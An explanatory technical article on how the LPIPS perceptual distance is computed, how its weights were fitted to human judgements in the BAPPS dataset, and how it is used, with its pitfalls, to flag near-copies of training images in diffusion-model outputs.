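# How LPIPS perceptual distance is computed and used to flag near-copies in generated images

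## What is LPIPS for, and what counts as a near-copy?

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures how different two images look. A program feeds both images through a neural network that can recognise objects in photographs, then compares the network's internal activity on the two. A result of 0 means the program found no difference, and higher values mean greater differences. Computer vision researchers published LPIPS in 2018 to judge how much blurring, compression and other processing had changed a picture. Other researchers have since used it to check whether an image from a generative model is a near-copy of an existing image.

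A well-known case of such copying comes from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written prompts. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) gave it the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, and it produced a portrait nearly identical to a photograph of Lotz in its training data. Researchers call this memorisation, meaning that a generative model reproduces particular training images, and the photograph here is the source image. Anyone can spot the copy by looking at the two pictures side by side. But Nasr and colleagues generated 175 million images in that experiment, and the training set held 160 million. That makes too many pairs for people to look through, so a program has to score how close the images look, and people can then inspect the closest ones.

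Newer models may copy less, though the evidence is patchy. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produces far fewer exact matches than earlier versions. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) relies on models with public lists of memorised prompts and leaves systematic study of more recent models to future work.

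### Why comparing pixels is not enough

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel in a colour image holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. The obvious way to compare two images of the same size is to subtract each number in one from the number at the same place in the other, square the differences and average them. The result is the mean squared error, or MSE. Nasr and colleagues used its square root, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

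$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the images and $d$ is how many numbers each contains. The two Lotz portraits are 0.031 apart on this scale. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02, so 0.031 is very close.

Pixel distance works well on a pair like that one, where the images line up, but it goes wrong when they don't. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a picture of Einstein in several ways and measured the mean squared error (MSE) between each version and the original. A plainly blurred version had an MSE of 308, while a version shifted slightly sideways, which looks almost unchanged, had an MSE of 871.

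The reason is simple enough. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and in most of a photograph the neighbours have similar values, so each number moves only a little even as the fine detail disappears. A sideways shift leaves all the detail intact but puts it in the wrong place for the subtraction. Wherever there is an edge, a light pixel now sits opposite a dark one. Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, point out that an offset of a single pixel can be enough to cause this. (The effect is strongest in pictures full of hair, foliage or fabric, and weak in pictures of fog.)

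Wang and Bovik used pixel values from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale above, their blurred Einstein is about 0.07 from the original and the shifted one about 0.12. Nasr and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1 to count an image's near-duplicates in the training set, which would accept the blurred Einstein as a duplicate and reject the shifted one. Shifts are common in practice because Stable Diffusion trains on a random square crop of any photograph that is not square. A fair comparison between an output and such a photograph has to try every possible alignment.

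An older remedy is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced. SSIM compares small windows of the two images where pixel distance compares single pixels. For a window $x$ in one image and the window $y$ at the same place in the other, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

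The $\mu$ terms are the average brightness of each window, and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances, which measure contrast. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the division stable in flat areas. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when the windows are identical. Averaging the scores over all windows gives one score for the whole image.

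SSIM fixes some of the problems with pixel distance. Wang and Bovik's Einstein pictures include one that is uniformly brighter or darker than the original and one with heavy JPEG damage, and both have an MSE of 309. SSIM gives the first 0.987 and the second 0.580, matching how a person would rank them. But it does badly on the shifted picture, scoring it 0.404 against 0.641 for the blurred one, because it still compares each window with the window at the same position. The 2004 version was designed for images that are already aligned.

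### What happens inside a convolutional network

LPIPS compares images using a convolutional neural network, a program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and transforms it in a series of steps called layers. In a classification network, the last layer produces a score for each category, such as "dog" or "truck".

CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of notes for a Stanford course, explains the main operation. A filter is a small block of numbers called weights. The program lays the filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. The total, usually with negative values set to zero, is an activation, and a large activation means the spot resembles the pattern in the filter. The program then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. Training sets the weights by starting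 from random values and adjusting them, over many labelled photographs, until the network's final scores tend to favour the right category.

Each filter produces its own grid of activations, called a channel, and a layer has many filters. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, takes in images 227 pixels square. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, which move across the image 4 pixels at a time. Each filter therefore stops at 55 positions across and 55 down, and the layer produces a 55 × 55 × 96 block of activations, called its feature map. Each of the map's 3,025 positions has 96 channel values, which together describe what the image contains at that spot, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of a certain colour. The next layer runs its own filters over this feature map.

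An activation's receptive field is the part of the original image that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows how to calculate its size. In AlexNet's first layer, the receptive field is 11 pixels across and neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart. A filter in the next layer that spans three neighbouring positions would have a receptive field 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels across. Receptive fields keep growing with depth, which is why the early layers pick up edges and blotches of colour while, according to the CS231n notes, later ones can respond to whole honeycomb or wheel-like patterns.

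A classifier's activations can reflect how alike two images look to a person because of what the network learns to ignore. It has to give a dog the same label when the dog is a few pixels to the left, in slightly worse light or behind some camera noise. So training pushes its activations to change little under alterations that people also tend to overlook, and to change a lot when edges, textures and parts of objects change. Johnson and colleagues demonstrated the connection by searching for a new image that produced nearly the same feature map as an original. When they matched an early layer, the new image was usually indistinguishable from the original by eye. When they matched a later layer, it kept the content and overall arrangement but lost the colours, textures and exact shapes.

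A classifier is supposed to treat two different dogs alike, but a copy detector has to tell them apart, so the network's final scores would be of little use for finding copies. The network's earlier feature maps, though, still record what is where in the picture.

### Where LPIPS came from

By 2016 researchers were training image-processing networks to reduce differences between feature maps, and they called these differences perceptual losses. Johnson and colleagues used a perceptual loss computed with the VGG network to transfer artistic styles and sharpen low-resolution images. The results looked good, but nobody had studied in depth how closely these measures agreed with human vision.

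In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected a large set of human judgements about small image patches and compared them with distances between neural network feature maps. The distances matched people's judgements better than MSE or SSIM did. Networks with random weights did much worse than trained ones. The team then used some of the judgements to adjust how much each channel counts, and called the adjusted distance LPIPS.

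Zhang and colleagues designed LPIPS for image processing. They wanted to measure whether a compressed image would pass for the original, or which of several programs had best sharpened, deblurred or coloured a picture. So when they asked people to compare patches, the patches were versions of one another, and people only had to judge how far the processing had changed them. A generated image may be unrelated to the image beside it, so LPIPS could do very well at its original job and still be a mediocre detector of copies.

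### Near-copies, style copies and unrelated pairs

A near-copy, such as the Lotz portrait, has the same content and layout as a source image apart from minor changes. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation and Multimodal* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and allows small changes in brightness or colour. The 1,200 image pairs assembled for the paper to test copy detectors include only about 25 near-copies, because modern models seldom produce them.

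Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) use a broader definition in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, counting an image as replicated content if even one foreground or background object appears identically in a training image. By that standard, a copied sofa in an otherwise new room is a replica, though the picture as a whole is not a near-copy. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, describes a borderline case called "template verbatims", in which a model reproduces a training image largely intact. To label one correctly, a checker must find the training image and mask part of the picture before comparing the two.

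A style copy shares a source image's overall look but not its specific objects or layout. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example from an audit of AI-generated art, in which five images had the warm palette and painterly texture of a religious scene by the Renaissance painter Correggio but a different subject and composition. The word "copy" is slightly misleading here, since many painters and models could arrive at that look without this particular Correggio. Somepalli and colleagues leave style out of their definition because they consider it highly subjective, and they add that the law does not usually treat a shared style as infringement.

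Two images are unrelated if they share only what any two pictures of the same kind of thing would share, like a generated spaniel and a photograph of a different spaniel. Showing a recognisable person does not by itself make an image a near-copy. Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a recognisable one, but even the closest training images were more than 0.3 away in pixel distance. They did not count it as memorised, though they noted that new pictures of real people can still harm those people's privacy.

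### From a score to a flag

LPIPS is a distance, despite the "similarity" in its name, so a low value means that two images are close. It often appears with SSIM, a similarity for which a high value means that they are close, so it is easy to misread one of them. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), for instance, uses MSE, SSIM and LPIPS together as signs of memorisation, and a memorised image should have a low MSE, a high SSIM and a low LPIPS.

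To check a generated image, a program measures its distance to every image in a reference set of possible source images. The closest image is the nearest neighbour. If its distance is below a chosen threshold, the program flags the pair as a near-copy. With a similarity score such as SSIM, the score must be above the threshold instead.

A false flag is a flagged pair that is not a near-copy. Nasr and colleagues got many of them when they searched for copies among generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Even with a strict pixel-distance threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. Any two blue skies have similar pixel values, whether or not a model copied one of them.

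The opposite error is a missed copy, a near-copy that the program does not flag. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, 94 images met the team's pixel-distance criterion of 0.15. The researchers also checked the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye and found 13 more near-copies of training images that did not meet the criterion.

A copy can also go unflagged if its source is not in the reference set. Somepalli and colleagues searched 12 million images for matches to the output of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on more than 2 billion. Their search covered less than one per cent of the possible sources, and they believe they probably underestimated the amount of copying. Changing the distance measure or the threshold would not find copies of images outside the set they searched.

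## How is the distance computed from two images?

An LPIPS program takes two colour images of the same size and returns one number. It adjusts the pixel values, runs each image through the backbone, collects the feature maps of several layers and compares the two sets of maps position by position. The filters and weights are fixed after training, so the same pair of images gives the same score on every run with the same settings.

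### Preparing the pixels

Most image files store the red, green and blue values of a pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The official LPIPS program works with values from −1 to 1, so a user first divides each number by 127.5 and subtracts 1. Black becomes −1, white becomes 1 and a middling grey lands near 0. The colours have to come in the order red, green, blue. (OpenCV, a widely used image library, loads them in the opposite order, and mixing up red and blue produces a wrong score without any error message.)

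The program then shifts and scales each colour separately. For values $R$, $G$ and $B$ between −1 and 1, it computes

$$R'=\frac{R+0.030}{0.458},\qquad G'=\frac{G+0.088}{0.448},\qquad B'=\frac{B+0.188}{0.450}$$

These constants come from the photographs used to train the backbone. A comment in torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.sample_similarity_lpips*, which is adapted from the official program, lists the averages and standard deviations that go with the pretrained networks. For red on a 0-to-1 scale, they are 0.485 and 0.229. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average becomes 2 × 0.485 − 1 = −0.030 and the standard deviation becomes 2 × 0.229 = 0.458. This step therefore gives the network inputs with the same centre and spread as its training photographs had. A white pixel ends up with a red value of about 2.25, and a black one with about −2.12.

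### Collecting the feature maps

The program runs the two images through the backbone separately and ignores the category scores at the end. It keeps the activations from a few layers, taken just after the network sets negative values to zero.

With AlexNet, LPIPS keeps all five convolutional layers, which have 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels, or 1,152 in total. This AlexNet is slightly later than the version that won the 2012 contest, which had 96 channels in its first layer. With VGG, LPIPS uses the 16-layer version, which has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, and keeps the last layer of each block, giving 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 + 512 = 1,472 channels. With SqueezeNet, a network designed to use very little memory, LPIPS keeps seven layers.

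The maps get coarser with depth. The code in pyiqa, a Python collection of image-quality measures, spells out AlexNet's filter sizes and steps, and from those one can work out the maps for an image 512 pixels square:

| AlexNet layer | Channels | Positions | Spacing between positions | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 127 × 127 | 4 pixels | 11 pixels |
| 2 | 192 | 63 × 63 | 8 pixels | 51 pixels |
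| 3 | 384 | 31 × 31 | 16 pixels | 99 pixels |
| 4 | 256 | 31 × 31 | 16 pixels | 131 pixels |
| 5 | 256 | 31 × 31 | 16 pixels | 163 pixels |

Each activation in the fifth layer depends on a square nearly a third as wide as the image. VGG's first map is much finer, with one position per pixel, and its last map is 32 × 32, with receptive fields 196 pixels wide.

### From feature maps to one number

At each position in a layer, each image now has a list of channel values. The program divides each value by the list's length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values. For example, the list (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). After this step every list has length 1, and only the proportions between the channels are left. The code adds $10^{-10}$ to the length so that a list of zeros doesn't cause a division by zero.

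Next the program subtracts one image's list from the other's at the same position, squares each difference, multiplies it by that channel's weight and adds up the results to get one number per position. It averages these numbers over all positions in the layer, does the same for the other layers and adds the averages together.

Zhang and colleagues write the whole calculation as their Equation 1:

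$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ and $x_0$ are the two images, and $l$ runs over the chosen layers. The feature map of layer $l$ has $H_l$ rows and $W_l$ columns, so $1/(H_lW_l)$ turns the sum over positions into an average. At row $h$ and column $w$, the vector of channel values, scaled to unit length, is $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ for $x$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}$ for $x_0$. The vector $w_l$ holds one weight per channel and is distinct from the column index $w$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of a vector's squared entries.

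In pseudocode, following the released programs:

```
function lpips(x, x0):                  # RGB, same size, values -1 to 1
    x  = (x  - shift) / scale           # separate constants for R, G, B
    x0 = (x0 - shift) / scale
    total = 0
    for each chosen layer l:
        y  = activations(x,  l)         # H x W positions, C channels
        y0 = activations(x0, l)
        for each position p:
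            u  = y[p]  / (length(y[p])  + 1e-10)
            u0 = y0[p] / (length(y0[p]) + 1e-10)
            D[p] = sum over channels c of  weight[l][c] * (u[c] - u0[c])^2
        total = total + average of D over all positions
    return total
```

Averaging over positions keeps the large early maps from outweighing the small later ones. On a 512-pixel image, AlexNet's first map has 16,129 positions and its fifth has 961, but each layer adds one average to the total. A layer's contribution therefore depends on its weights and on how much the two images differ at that depth.

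Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from people's judgements of altered image patches. They kept every weight at or above zero so that a bigger difference in a channel could not make two images count as closer. Many weights ended up at exactly zero. In the AlexNet version, these make up 79.7% of the weights in the first layer (leaving 13 of 64 channels that affect the score), 71.4% in the second, and 27.7% in the fifth and last (leaving 185 of 256). Across all five layers, about half of the channels have no effect on the score.

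### What the calculation looks like without weights

Setting every weight to 1 makes the geometry easier to see. Take two lists of length 1, $\hat u$ and $\hat v$, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Then

$$\lVert\hat u-\hat v\rVert^2=\lVert\hat u\rVert^2+\lVert\hat v\rVert^2-2\,\hat u\cdot\hat v=2-2\cos\theta$$

Without the learned weights, each position contributes twice the cosine distance, $1-\cos\theta$, between the two lists of numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe this unweighted version as equivalent to cosine distance, which is right apart from the factor of two. Users of the official package can compute it by switching the learned weights off.

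Since activations are never negative here, the angle between two lists cannot exceed 90 degrees, and each position contributes between 0 and 2 before weighting. The maximum unweighted score across five layers is therefore 10. With learned weights, the maximum for a layer is the sum of its two largest weights. A layer reaches this maximum if, at every position, one image activates only the channel with the largest weight and the other activates only the channel with the second largest. LPIPS is not a percentage, and its design does not cap it at 1.

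### Two places where the paper and the code disagree

Equation 1 multiplies the difference by $w_l$ and then squares the product, so the weight is squared too. The released code squares the difference first and then multiplies by the stored weight. The documentation for PIQA, another Python package that uses the official weights, matches the code: the weight multiplies a mean squared error. The stored weights therefore correspond to the squares of the weights in the equation. None of them is negative, so taking their square roots gives weights that work in the equation. The mismatch causes errors only if a program follows the equation literally and uses the official weights without this conversion.

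The other discrepancy is in how the layers are combined. In the caption to their diagram of the method, Zhang and colleagues describe averaging over positions "and across all layers", but their equation and the code add the layers up. For AlexNet and VGG, the sum is five times the average. The ranking of image pairs is the same either way, but a threshold of 0.2 on the sum corresponds to 0.04 on the average.

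### A worked example

A made-up network with two layers and two channels per layer illustrates the arithmetic. Layer 1 has two positions, A and B, and stored channel weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Layer 2 has one position and channel weights of 0.3 and 0.2.

| | Layer 1, position A | Layer 1, position B | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, first image | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | (1, 0) |
| Activations, second image | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
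| First image, length 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Second image, length 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Squared differences | (0.04, 0.04) | (0, 0) | (0.16, 0.64) |
| Weighted sum | 0.024 | 0 | 0.176 |

Position A gives 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.024. Averaging that with the 0 from position B gives 0.012 for layer 1. Layer 2 gives 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.176. The LPIPS distance is 0.012 + 0.176 = 0.188.

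With all weights at 1, position A contributes 0.08 and layer 2 contributes 0.8, for a total of 0.04 + 0.8 = 0.84. The weights change the scale as well as the balance between channels.

With the same numbers, squaring the stored weights, as a literal reading of Equation 1 requires, gives 0.045, about a quarter of the correct score. Averaging the two layers instead of summing them gives 0.094.

### Brightness, contrast and faint detail

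Position B adds nothing to the distance, even though the first image's activations there are twice the second's, because dividing each image's activations by their length removes the factor of two. Something similar happens when one picture is a lower-contrast version of the other. A filter that detects light-to-dark edges multiplies the pixels on one side of the edge by positive weights and the pixels on the other side by negative weights, so halving the difference in brightness across the edge halves the activation. If all the activations at a position shrink by the same factor, the division cancels that change too.

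Adding a constant to every pixel brightens the whole picture but hardly changes an edge filter's activation, because the filter's positive and negative weights cancel the constant. The weights of a filter that picks up patches of light or colour don't cancel it, so that filter's activation does change.

In a real network the cancellation is only partial, even for contrast. Each filter adds a fixed number to its total before the network sets negative values to zero, so halving the contrast doesn't exactly halve every activation. LPIPS also rescales only its own copies of the feature maps, so the next layer still receives the activations at their original strength. Changes in contrast and brightness therefore still affect the distance, but LPIPS is fairly tolerant of them. This tolerance mostly helps in finding near-copies, because a slightly faded reproduction of a photograph still counts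 as a copy.

The drawback is that faint activations count as much as strong ones. If the lists at position A were (0.003, 0.004) and (0.004, 0.003), a thousand times weaker, the position would still contribute 0.024. A trace of grain in a clear sky can therefore add as much per position as a change to a face. A larger safety number in the division reduces this effect. A modified LPIPS program shared on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning models and code, adds 0.00001 to the squared length before taking the root, and again to the result. There, the faint pair contributes about 0.017, while the original (3, 4) and (4, 3) still give 0.024. Few positions in an ordinary photograph are likely to be that faint, but this is another small reason two LPIPS programs can give different distances.

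### LPIPS is a squared distance

Write $a_{lc}$ for the stored weight of channel $c$ in layer $l$. For each image, take every rescaled activation, multiply it by $\sqrt{a_{lc}/(H_lW_l)}$ and string all the results together into one long list, $\Phi(x)$. Then the whole of LPIPS reduces to

$$d(x,x_0)=\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\rVert^2$$

This is the square of the ordinary straight-line distance in a space with about 2.7 million dimensions for AlexNet on a 512-pixel image. The number of dimensions affects how much computation a search takes.

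Squared distances can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Take one layer with a single position and weights of 1, and three images whose activations there are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The second image is 2 − 2cos 45° ≈ 0.59 from each of the others, but they are 2 − 2cos 90° = 2 from each other, which is more than 0.59 + 0.59. The square roots are straight-line distances and do obey the inequality, since 0.77 + 0.77 is more than 1.41.

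If two generated images are both at an LPIPS distance of 0.1 from the same photograph, their distance from each other is at most $(\sqrt{0.1}+\sqrt{0.1})^2=0.4$, not 0.2, because the triangle inequality holds for the square root of LPIPS rather than for LPIPS itself. Two outputs can therefore each be close to a source image without being especially close to one another, so anyone grouping outputs into families of copies should compare each one directly with the source. Some search methods use the triangle inequality to skip comparisons that cannot produce a closer match. With LPIPS, these methods have to use the square root, which never changes which image is nearest, or they may skip the true nearest neighbour.

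A distance of 0 does not prove that two images are identical, either, because their activations could differ only in channels with zero weight or only in overall strength, as at position B.

### When part of the picture matches

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the picture is the same in both images, in the same place, and the rest is different. In layer $l$ the matching positions contribute 0. If the remaining positions average $b_l$, the average for the whole layer is $(1-f)\,b_l$. Adding up the layers gives

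$$d\approx(1-f)\,b,\qquad b=\sum_l b_l$$

so the score is roughly the distance between the parts that differ, scaled down by how much of the picture they fill.

LPIPS averages distance over the whole frame, which can make it misleading for copy detection. Two photographs of unrelated products on the same plain white background would score about 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if the background fills 80% of the frame and the products differ by 0.6 on average over the rest. A generated living room might contain a sofa copied exactly from a training image, in the same place and covering a quarter of the frame. If everything around the sofa is new and 0.7 away on average, that pair would score about 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.53. The pair with the copied sofa would therefore score more than four times as far apart as the pair with no copied object.

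The formula is approximate because each activation depends on a patch of pixels, its receptive field, which can cross the edge of the matching area. An activation just inside the edge also depends on pixels outside the area, so its contribution isn't quite 0. An activation just outside depends partly on matching pixels, which lowers its difference. These errors have opposite signs but may not cancel. They are small in the first layer, where an AlexNet activation depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, and large in the fifth, where the patch is 163 pixels wide. If a matching strip is narrower than 163 pixels, every fifth-layer activation in it also depends on pixels outside the strip. The formula is a reasonable approximation for a copied area in the middle of a large image, but a poor one for scattered fragments.

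### The distance map

Averaging discards the locations of the differences, but pyiqa's code for ST-LPIPS has an option called "spatial" that keeps them. ST-LPIPS is a 2022 variant that changes the backbone to handle small shifts better and leaves the other steps the same. Instead of averaging, the option enlarges each layer's grid of weighted differences to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, then adds the layers together to produce a map with one distance per pixel.

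In the worked example, layer 2 has one position, which covers the whole picture, so its 0.176 applies everywhere. The map is therefore 0.024 + 0.176 = 0.200 at A and 0.176 at B, and its average is the original score of 0.188. For a real network, the map's average may differ slightly from the score because the enlargement doesn't always preserve the average.

If low values appear dark, the map for the living room with the copied sofa would be dark over the sofa and bright elsewhere. The sofa's outline would be fuzzy because much of the map comes from layers whose positions are 16 pixels apart and whose receptive fields are far wider than that. A checker can use the map to see whether a moderate score comes from one matching region or from a general resemblance. The checker still has to look at that region to tell whether the match is a copied sofa or a blank wall.

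The same code can return each layer's contribution separately, 0.012 and 0.176 in the example. These values help distinguish a pair that differs mainly in fine texture, which the early layers detect, from one that differs in larger shapes.

### Which backbone

LPIPS users have to choose one of the three networks, and much published work doesn't explain the choice. PyPI's *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, the page for the official software package, recommends AlexNet for measuring distances. AlexNet is the default, the fastest and, by the developers' account, the most accurate for that purpose. VGG is closer to the older perceptual losses, and the developers suggest it for training another network to produce images.

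AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet scored similarly in the original tests. People judged which of two altered patches was closer to an unaltered one, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often the weighted distance picked the same patch. It agreed with a judgement 69.8% of the time with AlexNet, 69.2% with VGG and 70.0% with SqueezeNet, while people scored 73.9% on the same test. On patches from real image-processing programs, AlexNet was slightly ahead at 65.3%, compared with 65.1% for SqueezeNet and 64.1% for VGG. Such small differences are a weak reason to prefer one network for finding copies, which is a different task.

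The three networks have similar accuracy, but their scores do not share a common scale. Each network has its own channels and learned weights, and those weights were fitted to people's judgments of which patch was closer, not how far away it was. A distance of 0.3 can therefore mean quite different degrees of resemblance with AlexNet and with VGG.

A raw LPIPS value means little on its own. In an example from *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*, a page in the documentation of the Python library TorchMetrics, SqueezeNet gives distances of about 0.10 between images of random noise, each 100 pixels square and generated independently. One stretch of noise probably activates the channels in much the same proportions as any other, so the lists of activations look alike after rescaling. Someone who treated 0.1 as a small LPIPS distance would mistake these unrelated images for near-copies.

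### Versions 0.0 and 0.1

The official package has two versions of the calculation, 0.0 (the initial release) and 0.1 (the current one). The pyiqa documentation describes a "normalization bug" in version 0.0. In the official code, choosing 0.0 skips the shift and scale described above, so the network receives pixel values between −1 and 1. The backbone was trained on values covering more than twice that range. Its filters still work on the narrower range, but the input amounts to a photograph with less than half its normal contrast.

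Each version of the calculation has its own fitted weights, so the old version still gives sensible results, but its numbers differ from the new version's. The developers ask researchers to state which version they used. The software package is numbered separately. For example, release 0.1.4 of the package still lets users choose version 0.0 of the calculation.

### Input range and image size

LPIPS implementations differ in the input they expect, but they rarely raise an error when given something else, because a network can process any grid of numbers.

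| Package | Values it takes by default | Default backbone | What it returns by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (official) | −1 to 1 | AlexNet | one distance per pair |
| TorchMetrics | −1 to 1 | AlexNet | average over all pairs |
| pyiqa | 0 to 1 | AlexNet | one distance per pair |
| torch-fidelity | 0 to 255 | VGG only | one distance per pair |
| PIQA | 0 to 1 in its example | AlexNet | average over all pairs |

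Giving the official program values from 0 to 1 turns black into mid-grey, so the network receives a pale picture with half its contrast. LPIPS is fairly tolerant of contrast changes, so the scores will probably still look plausible, which makes the mistake hard to notice. The opposite mistake, giving pyiqa values from −1 to 1, stretches them to the range −3 to 1 and makes shadows far darker than black. With torch-fidelity, values from 0 to 1 make both images almost black.

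The last column matters too, because averaging over a batch can hide a near-copy. If a batch holds one near-copy pair at 0.02 and nine unrelated pairs at 0.6, the average is 0.54. To detect copies, the user has to switch the averaging off, which both TorchMetrics and PIQA allow.

Image size also affects the score, because a convolutional network's receptive fields stay the same number of pixels wide whatever the size of the image. An activation in AlexNet's fifth layer depends on 64% of the width of an image 256 pixels across, but only 16% of the width of the same image at 1,024 pixels. The network therefore compares whole objects at the smaller size and details of them at the larger. Shrinking an image also averages neighbouring pixels, which removes grain and fine texture along with any differences in them. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights on patches only 64 pixels square, and tested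 their networks on an older collection of whole images at five sizes, from 128 to 512 pixels on the shorter side.

AlexNet's filters and steps also require an image at least 31 pixels on each side, and VGG needs at least 16. CIFAR-10 photographs, at 32 pixels square, are just large enough for AlexNet, but its last three layers then have only one position each. As a result, three of the five terms in the sum no longer compare the layouts of the two images region by region.

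Two images must have the same dimensions to be compared, so most checks on generated images need some resizing. torch-fidelity has an option that resizes both images to a square. This squashes a wide photograph, so it no longer lines up with a generated image that is a square crop of it. Cropping the photograph to the matching square before resizing would avoid the distortion, but someone has to choose where to crop.

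LPIPS scores are directly comparable only if they were computed with the same backbone, version, image size, resizing method and input range. Summing the layers instead of averaging them only multiplies every score by a constant, which a reader can undo. Changing the backbone or the image size can reverse the order of two pairs, which no conversion factor can correct. A near-copy cut-off of 0.2 reported for VGG on 256-pixel images may therefore flag far more or far fewer pairs with AlexNet at 512 pixels. Anyone reusing a published cut-off has to reproduce the original settings or measure a new one.

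## How was LPIPS fitted to human judgements?

The channel weights in LPIPS were fitted to judgements people made on a website about small patches of photographs. Zhang and colleagues published these judgements as the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity (BAPPS) dataset. It contains 484,000 judgements of which of two altered patches is closer to the original, plus 28,800 answers from a separate test in which people said whether two patches were the same.

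### What BAPPS contains

Each patch is 64 pixels square. The team used small patches partly because whole photographs vary too much to sample well, and even a 64-pixel colour patch contains 12,288 numbers. Small patches also keep people's attention on blur, noise and texture, since they seldom show enough of an object for its meaning to matter. This suits a measure of image damage better than it suits copy detection, where a checker often wants to know whether two pictures show the same object.

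The team altered the patches with 20 ordinary distortions, including changes of colour and contrast, several kinds of noise, blurring, JPEG compression, and small shifts and warps. Applying these one after another gave 308 more. The team also trained 96 neural networks on tasks such as removing noise or adding colour, each for only one pass over 1.3 million training photographs. The aim was to collect the smears and odd textures that networks leave behind, so the networks didn't need to do their tasks well.

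BAPPS also includes the output of real programs, used only for testing. Some of these programs enlarge low-resolution photographs, and they include about 20 entries from each of three tracks of a 2017 contest. Others generate new frames between two frames of a video, sharpen shaky footage or colour black-and-white pictures.

| Part of BAPPS | Examples | Answers per example | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
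| Ordinary distortions | 56,600 | 2 | fitting |
| Network-made distortions | 38,100 | 2 | fitting |
| A mixture of the two | 56,600 | 2 | fitting |
| Ordinary distortions | 4,700 | 5 | testing |
| Network-made distortions | 4,700 | 5 | testing |
| Enlarging (super-resolution) | 10,900 | 5 | testing |
| Video deblurring | 9,400 | 5 | testing |
| Colouring | 4,700 | 5 | testing |
| Inventing video frames | 1,900 | 5 | testing |
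| Same-or-different pairs | 9,600 | 3 | testing |

The distorted patches for fitting and testing come from two different photograph collections, so a good test score can't come from having seen the same photographs. It could still come from having seen the same kinds of distortion, so the four sets from real programs are the harder and more useful test.

### Which patch is closer?

The main test is a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). A person sees an original patch $x$ and two altered versions, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has to pick the one closer to $x$. People took about three seconds per choice.

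The team recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay. This made it affordable to collect hundreds of thousands of answers, but the team could not control the workers' screens, lighting or viewing distance. To catch careless workers, the team included 15 questions with obvious answers, such as a choice between a very noisy patch and a slightly noisy one. About 90% of workers got at least 14 of them right.

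Zhang and colleagues collected only two answers per training example to cover far more patches and distortions. A conventional image-quality study collects many ratings of a small number of pictures, and the largest earlier dataset had 500,000 judgements of 3,000 distorted images. With only two answers, any single training example is unreliable, and the fitting depends on errors averaging out over 151,400 of them.

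### Same or different?

People can judge similarity by different criteria in a forced choice, and collecting more answers would not fix this. Asked whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, a person can reasonably go by colour or by shape. Workers comparing patches could likewise decide that colour mattered more than sharpness. Some later work names the aspect to compare in the question, and *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) scores models separately on each named aspect of an image.

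To address this, the BAPPS team ran a second test that has a right answer. In this test of just noticeable differences (JND), a worker sees one patch for a second, a blank gap for a quarter of a second, then another patch for a second, and says whether the two patches were the same. The second patch is usually a distorted version of the first. Workers have little time to choose what to attend to, and they don't need to, because the patches are either identical or not.

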